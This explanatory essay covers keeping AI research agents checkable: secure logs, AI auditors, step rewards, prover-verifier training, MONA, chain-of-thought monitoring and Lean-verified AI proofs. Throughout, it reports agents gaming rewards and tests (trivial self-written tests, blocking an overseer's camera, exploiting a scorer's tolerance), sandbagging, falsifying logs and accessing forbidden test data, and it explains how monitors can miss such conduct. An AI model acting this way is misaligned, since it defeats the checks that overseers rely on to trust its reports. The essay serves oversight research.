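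Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints. The structure may explain the difference, but it was not assigned at random, and the laboratories may have differed in other ways. The ratings came from language models that read only the text, which is a weak way to judge rigour.

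The lack of new ideas was clearest in continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Only 20% of the agents' studies in this field introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of human papers. But the human papers had all been selected by major conferences, while the agents' studies had not been through similar selection. It is also unclear whether the record-keeping contributed, because no comparable group of agents worked without it. Sharing results may have contributed. In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores clustered around an early leader, much as Anthropic's undirected agents clustered around self-training.

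### The right number from the wrong run

Linking a number to a file helps only if the file supports the claim. Suppose the agent in the school study reports that pupils over fourteen miss two fewer days a year, but the two-day figure in its files is for pupils over sixteen. A program that only searches the files for the number will find it and approve the claim.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that this kind of error is common. They labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers that agents had written for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these.

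The team built a stricter program that also checks whether the words around a number identify the right result. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators could trace 78 of them (92%) to a proper source. But it certified fewer than a quarter of the claims it examined, and people could trace most of the rest too. A journal could use the program to save reviewers time on certified claims, but would be wrong to treat the others as false. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

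Agents could avoid many of these errors by not copying numbers into papers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system in which the research agent must supply one program that regenerates every reported number, table and figure from the saved results, without calling an AI model. The agent could still choose the wrong file, but a reviewer could see in the program which file it used.

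### How reliably AI audits AI

Audit agents also need checking. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on agent transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. They set each auditor to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without misbehaviour. At that rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do. In most of the sandbagging cases, however, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instructions from its reasoning, so unprompted sandbagging may look different.

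Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Suppose an auditor catches a share s of the bad runs and wrongly flags a share a of the good ones. If it flags a share q of all runs, the share that is really bad is

π = (q − a) / (s − a)

An auditor that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones might flag 80 runs out of 1,000. The formula gives π = 4%, or 40 bad runs. The auditor has caught 32 of them and raised 48 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong even though the estimate of the total is right. The estimate depends on knowing the auditor's error rates. If the false-alarm rate were really 6%, the same 80 flags would imply about 27 bad runs instead of 40.

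The choice of auditor can also change the verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers, with the same instructions and scoring rules but a different software setup. It ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. A rule that journals accept only papers that pass an AI audit would therefore mean little unless it named the auditor.

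Audit agents can share the blind spots of the agents they audit, especially if both run on the same model. They can also be too trusting. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents, it had other agents read the transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote its warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. METR also said that its analysis would not have held up if the reading agents had been deceptive.

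### Storage, reading and structure

The text of a record takes little space to store. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, about four characters on average). At five million tokens each, they would take up roughly 26 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Saved datasets and trained models can be far larger, so a laboratory might instead keep the code and settings needed to recreate them.

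Reading the record can be expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models for its investigation, or about $300 per transcript, although that total includes analysing a message board the agents had used. The agents' journal spent $52.65 on 1,408 reviews, less than four cents each, but a reviewer that never opens the files cannot tell whether a paper's claims match its code. A laboratory could reduce the cost by auditing only the results it plans to rely on, especially if the record is organized well enough that the auditor doesn't have to read all of it.

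Adding structure takes some effort and reduces flexibility. In *Symposium*, Pratt (2026) proposes a shared record in which every scientific argument must have a claim, its scope, a verdict, the reasoning behind it and the decision it is meant to inform. Agents may cite only material that its publisher has explicitly offered as evidence. Most fields take free text because a rigid vocabulary would not suit every science. Pratt acknowledges that software can check whether an agent has filled in a field but not whether it has thought about the answer. Pratt illustrates the design with invented examples, so it is not yet clear whether the required fields improve reasoning.

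### Who can change the record

AI agents have falsified logs of their own work, so a record is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol makes changes detectable by chaining its entries together. Each entry carries a code that the software calculates from the entry's contents and the code before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A hash function computes a code from a log entry and the code of the entry before it, and changing even one character gives a completely different code. If someone alters the third entry of a hundred, its code no longer matches, and correcting that code means recalculating every code after it. Anyone who controls the whole log can do this. To detect such changes, the laboratory can regularly send the latest code to a computer that the agent cannot reach. If someone later rewrites an entry covered by that code, the recalculated code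 won't match the stored one.

It is simpler to have the scaffold write the log somewhere the agent cannot change it. Auditors need similar limits. The standard audit agent in *DiscoveryAgent* has no tools for writing or editing files. A second version can run new analyses but must save them in a separate folder so that nobody confuses its work with the original.

Some systems still rely partly on the agent obeying its instructions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the research agent keeps its records in its own folder. Its instructions forbid it to read the records of earlier runs, but the software doesn't block access to them. The protein project shows why this is risky, since its agent also had instructions not to obtain the test data.

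A secure log can still record false results. One agent in the 936-agent experiment submitted a study whose code replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A perfectly secure log would have preserved those false successes, but also the code, where the agent editing the journal found the problem.

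## Legible reasoning as a requirement in training

A complete log is of little use if nobody can follow the reasoning in it. Developers can try to prevent this during training by rewarding a model for work that people or other models can check. These agents may be easier to supervise, but they may never learn methods that work better than any that their supervisors understand.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

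A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and write 1/4. The answer is right, but the same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who marked only the answer to 16/64 would give full marks and miss the mistake, which would be obvious from the pupil's steps.

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning have the same choice. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward scores each of the T steps, and the model's total is

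R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school maths problems. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. The difference was larger in the reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, human raters found a mistake in 12.4% of those from the best model trained on answers alone and 3.8% of those from a model rewarded for each step.

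The step rewards may not have caused that gap, because the second model had also imitated human solutions first. Another model that had imitated the same solutions and then earned rewards only for its answers made mistakes in 3.7%. The raters also often disagreed. The 12.4% would have been 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

Step-by-step feedback looked much better six months later in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled 800,000 individual steps in solutions to harder problems, and the team used the labels to train a reward model. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. One doubtful step can therefore give a long solution a low score, and even eight steps that are each 95% likely to be correct give a score of only 0.66.

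The team then generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. But the team never used these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment therefore shows that step labels help to pick out good solutions, but it did not test whether step rewards teach a model to reason well.

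Today's reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Their developers have relied heavily on outcome rewards, and step rewards did not become the main way of training models to reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, gives the likely reasons. Outcome rewards require few resources and scale easily wherever a program can check the answer, although they don't show which step caused a failure. Step rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to game if they are badly specified.

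Researchers have kept using step rewards mainly by automating them. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the Math-Shepherd method labels steps without human help, and the PRIME method derives step rewards from outcome labels. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would score perfectly by that measure, because the answer is right even though the step is invalid. Automatic labels may speed up training, but they don't require anyone to find the step reasonable, so they lose much of what made step rewards attractive for supervision.

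### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training on answers alone can also make solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model this way on school maths. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several times within one answer, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

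The team's remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

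The game includes a sneaky role because a weak verifier has blind spots, which a prover rewarded only for being convincing would learn to exploit. Each successful trick becomes training data for the next verifier, so the tricks get harder to find. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong solution that any similar model could write.

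The team also tested whether the solutions had become easier for people to check. It hired 75 checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution and made almost 16,000 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from the end of training about as accurately as those the model had written before this training, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. The prover had not been trained on human judgements, so what made a solution easy for the small model to check apparently made it easy for people as well.

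The model trained to reason legibly gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained on answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

A loss of accuracy that large is hard to justify unless mistakes do a lot of harm. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and accepting a wrong one loses 100. The legible model, which is right 60% of the time, averages 60 points per problem if checkers catch all its mistakes. The other model, which is right 80% of the time, also averages 60 even if checkers catch none of its mistakes. If accepting a wrong answer loses 300 points instead, the legible model still averages 60 when checkers catch all its mistakes, while the other averages only 50 when they catch half of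 its mistakes.

The human test also measured only how legible solutions were within 45 seconds. A solution that is unclear at that point may be clear after ten minutes, and scientists who plan to rely on a result can usually spend that long on it. The results also depended on the size of the verifier. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

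Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their training setup caused part of the loss in accuracy, because it required the model to find the answer and present it clearly in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof.

Using small, older models, Kim and Lee trained a solver only to give correct answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. In their version of the original game, one model did both jobs and got 22.3% right.

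The loss of accuracy had almost disappeared, though the comparison may favor the translator. In Kim and Lee's version of the original game, the model could not reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may have hurt its performance. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They counted a translation as faithful if it ended in the same answer as the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. A translator could meet that standard with an argument unrelated to how the solver reached the answer.

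### Approval before the outcome

Each step of a research project can look fine even when the steps together amount to cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *MONA* with a language model that had to write ten tests for a program and then write the program. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed.

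With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests because they would raise its score later. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Rewarding the steps did not help because every test was correct.

Their method, MONA (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), removes the incentive to do this. Ignoring any discount for delay, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent at step i to maximise

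rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA trains it to maximise only

rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer approved of each part. When Farquhar and colleagues trained the programming model this way, using the same scores as before, it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on hidden tests.

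In a simpler experiment, an agent on a grid of 16 squares earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box fall in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. If pushing in one box takes 8 moves and blocking the camera to push in both takes 20, the agent earns 0.92 the first way and 1.80 the second. An agent that maximizes the sum of its future rewards should therefore block the camera.

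Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from data that the original team released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The overseer in this experiment was unrealistically good, since the team had calculated its approval from a program that already played the game as intended. Heath replaced this overseer with one that had to learn which moves to approve. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, which shows that an agent can avoid cheating and still fail at the task. Heath trained the agent for about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, so longer training might have helped.

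MONA also has limits that a better overseer would not remove. It does nothing about a cheat that fits into a single step, such as a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It stops training from rewarding cheats that take several steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't cheat that way.

### Good ideas that an overseer would reject

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, they understood that the move, now known as Move 37, was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the overseer would not have approved of it at the time.

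A research agent trained with MONA would likewise have little reason to learn to propose an experiment whose value becomes clear only three experiments later, even if the agent could work out that the experiment would succeed. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, whose mistakes they consider mostly detectable and limited in harm. They developed it for more capable systems that may cheat in ways people cannot detect.

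The restriction still allows steps the overseer could not have thought of, because the overseer only has to see a step's value when the agent proposes it. Judging plans is usually easier than making them. An overseer can also put more work into judging, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or even whole research projects to assess one kind of step. The agent could explain its proposal first, which would let the overseer approve more unfamiliar ideas but would also give the agent a reason to be persuasive.

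The overseer must judge a step without trying it to see what happens. If approval depends on the actual outcome, training again favours whatever leads to a high score, including plans that nobody understands. This requirement also rules out step labels like Math-Shepherd's. Developers can let approval depend partly on outcomes, but Farquhar and colleagues expect that the more it does, the higher the agent will score and the less safe it will be.

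Approval in advance has an advantage for research that is unrelated to cheating, because an overseer can approve of a well-chosen experiment that then fails. Manso used a model of innovation to show why rewarding early success discourages people from trying new methods. An agent trained with MONA would not face that problem, but it would try only the new methods that its overseer already found promising.

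### The reasoning that models write before answering

Reasoning models already produce a great deal of text that people can read, without having been trained to make it legible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that developers should try to preserve this legibility. According to the paper, the text is informative because models need to write things down on hard tasks and tend to do so even on easier ones.

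Most language models have to write down intermediate results to do long calculations. A model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and the results of the last layer can return to the first only as text. A model with 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation, needs at least ten passes to do 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. It therefore has to write down at least nine intermediate results. People can usually read these notes because the model first learned to write from human text.

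The notes may still omit important reasoning. A model can reason briefly without writing anything down, and it may record only part of a longer chain of reasoning. The text can also be readable without revealing why the model made a choice. In Miao's immigration experiment, agents with opposing personas gave respectable statistical reasons for choices that tended to suit their side. A research agent's written reasoning could therefore be readable or faithful without being both.

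Training can make a model's reasoning less legible and less faithful. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for answers has no reason to keep writing clear English, and Kirchner's maths model is an example of how clarity can suffer. But if developers grade the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of the reasoning it uses. Step rewards, which researchers introduced partly to make reasoning easier to follow, could therefore make it less faithful. Even if developers don't grade the reasoning, they may change it by training the model to give pleasing final answers, since the same network writes both.

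Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how informative a model's written reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. If the reasoning becomes less informative during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they do not want developers to protect the reasoning in every case. If grading it made a model much better behaved, they think a small loss of informativeness could be worth accepting.

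Readability is fairly easy to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score the text for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). Neither score can establish faithfulness, because a clear and complete argument that a model made up after reaching its answer could score well on both.

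*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead asks whether the text helps a reader predict what the model will do. In terms of information theory, the gain is

I = H(A | X) − H(A | X, C)

H measures uncertainty in bits, A is the model's behaviour, X is the task and C is the written reasoning. Suppose someone who knows only the task thinks the agent in the school study is equally likely to drop or keep the schools with patchy records. That is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the choice with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied 0.53 bits. If the text contains no information about the choice, even a perfect reader cannot use it to improve the prediction. A reader may also fail because the text is hard to understand, or may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text.

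The 2026 evidence on frontier models is mixed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* says that these models' recent gains in what they can do without written reasoning already cast doubt on how long people can rely on that reasoning. As models can do more without it, fewer tasks require them to reason in writing. But the paper also reports that training models to be monitorable worked, even on models whose reasoning had become less informative, and made their reasoning more faithful. Training the reasoning directly therefore does not always damage it, although it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training.

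Korbak and colleagues describe experimental models that do many steps of reasoning in their internal numbers instead of in words, which they call latent reasoning. Such a model might write nothing before its answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers might then need a second model to translate the internal reasoning into text. That is much harder than Kim and Lee's task, because they could check a translation against the solver's final answer, while nobody has a correct account of a network's internal reasoning to check against.

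### When an explanation can come later

How much a legibility requirement limits discovery depends on when it applies. If it applies to every step, as with MONA, it excludes whatever the overseer does not yet understand, and better engineering can reduce that loss but not eliminate it. If it applies to the finished result, as with Kim and Lee's translator, the agent can use any method and explain the result afterwards. The second arrangement is plainly better for discovery, but it leaves open when the later explanation is good enough.

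An explanation given afterward is good enough when it proves the result by itself. The pupil who reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes could later show that both numbers are divisible by 16. This proves the answer, even though the pupil first reached it by a bad method. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish between explaining how a model reasoned and giving a solution that others can verify. For a mathematical theorem, a verifiable solution is enough, and a computer can even check a proof that nobody understands.

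A pupil who cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, but a proof that the answer is right doesn't help predict what the pupil will do with 12/24. If people want to reuse an agent's method, they need an explanation of the method it really used. One of Anthropic's agents scored well on maths problems by picking the most common answer, which an elegant justification of each answer would have hidden but its code would have revealed. A later explanation of a method can therefore work if people can compare it with the code and test the method on new data. The worry about "alien science" is that people may eventually be unable to follow either the explanation or the code.

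A later explanation is much weaker when the strength of a result depends on how the agent found it. A translator could not tell from the school study's final analysis how many age groups the agent tried before settling on pupils over fourteen. Readers still need a log of what the agent tried, or a test on new schools, to judge the result.

An explanation given after a harmful step also comes too late to prevent the harm. AlphaGo could safely play a move that nobody understood, because the rules of Go determined the winner and the worst outcome was a lost game. In a laboratory, a baffling step might be brilliant or a mistake that the score fails to penalise, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that people may be unable to tell which. If the step is inexpensive and reversible, the agent can try it and explain the result. For hazardous or irreversible steps, it makes more sense for people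 to approve them first, as King suggests, even though they will sometimes reject a good idea.

For most computational research, then, developers could leave the agent's working notes ungraded and require a legible account only of what it submits. The notes would stay in the log, and they are more informative if nobody has trained the agent to make them look good. The weak point is training the model that writes the account. Kirchner's game and Kim and Lee's translator both used training problems with known answers. Open research questions don't have known answers, so developers would have to train on solved problems and hope that the skill carries over. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of school maths problems and did not test whether it does.

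## Machine-checked mathematics and automated evaluators

Most open research questions have no answer key, but a computer can check a mathematical proof without one. If every step follows from the axioms, the theorem is true no matter how the agent found the proof. This makes mathematics the best case for letting agents choose their own methods.

Selective reporting also does no damage here. An agent that tries a thousand proofs and reports the only one that works has still proved the theorem, whereas the most striking result from a thousand analyses of the school data is probably a fluke. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), but the failed attempts do not weaken the proofs.

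### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof on paper skips steps that readers can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof instead justifies every step using the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, starts from the definition of an even number, by which the two numbers are 2k and 2m for some whole numbers k and m. It then cites the rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which shows that the sum is also twice a whole number. A program called the kernel checks that the definition is stated correctly, that the rule is an axiom or an earlier theorem, and that it applies here. The kernel has only the minimum machinery needed to build and check statements in Lean's logic,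 according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*. The software that searches for proofs can be any size and work in any way, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

Until recently, few mathematicians had the time to write formal proofs, which a computer can check. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

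People still have to check some things themselves. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what the paper says?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

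Buzzard shows how easily someone can misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem is false if it is written for all natural numbers, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof, so someone would probably notice the mistake.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement also required c to be smaller than a, it would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of a worthless theorem.

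Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. One statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The code may also prove less than the paper does. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

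An agent could also assume what it was supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and unfinished steps appear in that list as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says only Lean's three standard axioms should appear. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the statement in a trusted file, building the proof in a sandbox, and having a separate program confirm that the proof matches the statement.

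### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

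On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Alpöge had noticed how two ideas worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar approach to the real problem. Claude then did much of the rest, using parts of number theory outside Alpöge's expertise. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions.

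Alpöge published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long. Torres (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's questions. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to read thousands of lines of new definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, separately checked all 175,187 files and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on the three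 standard axioms.

None of these people had to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. They also didn't need a log of Claude's work, a plan written in advance or a count of its failed attempts.

On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. According to Torres, within hours readers using AI models told Vakil about problems they had found in it. A proof written for people can therefore take much longer to check than a formal proof that nobody can read.

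On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems. The longest check, with six kernels, took five hours. A checker like this makes simplification much safer, because a rewrite that breaks the argument won't pass.

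### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so a clever method could reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

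OpenAI's algorithm does escape it. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps grows roughly as

2^(n log log n / √(log n))

apart from constants and smaller factors. With logarithms to base 2 and the constants ignored, the exponent is n when there are 2¹⁶ variables, n/2 when there are 2²⁵⁶ and n/16 when there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is what the hypothesis ruled out.

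The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could hold. A scoring program that timed the algorithm on examples would have found no improvement over brute force, so only a proof could show that the algorithm was a breakthrough.

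Anthropic found a refutation independently. According to the provenance statement in its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and wrote 14 million tokens in doing so. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

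OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Within two days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that don't aim for the best possible speed. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's and doesn't say whether O'Donnell or Kintali used AI. Less than a month after the announcement, a blogger with a physics PhD sketched the argument for general readers (Siggy, 2026, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*).

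### Proof and understanding

A common worry about leaving agents free is that they will produce results nobody understands. So far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports this worry. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He put the Riemann proof last, behind a readable proof about idealized fluids and a rougher one about fluids with friction. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

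The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became accessible much faster than the Riemann proof, although a model had found Anthropic's core algorithm without human input and an expert had guided the search for the Riemann proof. Human guidance doesn't guarantee an understandable result. The length of the argument and the amount of mathematics it uses probably matter more, since the Riemann proof draws on much of modern number theory. Two cases can't settle the question, but they give little support to a rule that people must direct the search.

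Mathematicians also struggle to understand human proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a handwritten proof. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted their authors and readers.

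Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, takes a stricter view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority, and says he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That seems right as a description of personal knowledge. But this differs from most appeals to authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on Alpöge's proof.

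Many mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that a theorem is true. Almost all of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing areas. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it offers this. Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved in the 1990s, and Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formal proof of it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

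A proof checker can replace rules about how an agent finds a theorem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the result still need a readable account. They can ask for one afterwards, and a checked proof gives them something reliable to work from. They should confirm that the account describes the proof that passed. Torres cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September 2026 result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Someone who studied the written proof would have learned an argument that Lean had not checked.

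### Search against a scoring program

Researchers can't state most problems as theorems in Lean, but they can often write a program that scores a proposed answer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses such scores to guide a search:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring program.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier programs that scored well and shows them to a language model.
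3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, and the scoring program grades its output.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs, along with some that take different approaches, and goes back to the second step.

The model can propose any change, so the quality of the results depends on the scoring program. One of AlphaEvolve's early results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best-known older method, from 1969, needs 49. A program can check such a method completely. For each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry in the answer, one number must exactly match its correct value, which is either 0 or 1. A computer can check all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers almost instantly.

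Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, many of which were harder to score. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. It was also very good at finding weaknesses in the scoring. In one problem, it had to place points so that each had four others at the same distance from it. The scoring program treated distances as equal if they differed by a tiny amount, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place.

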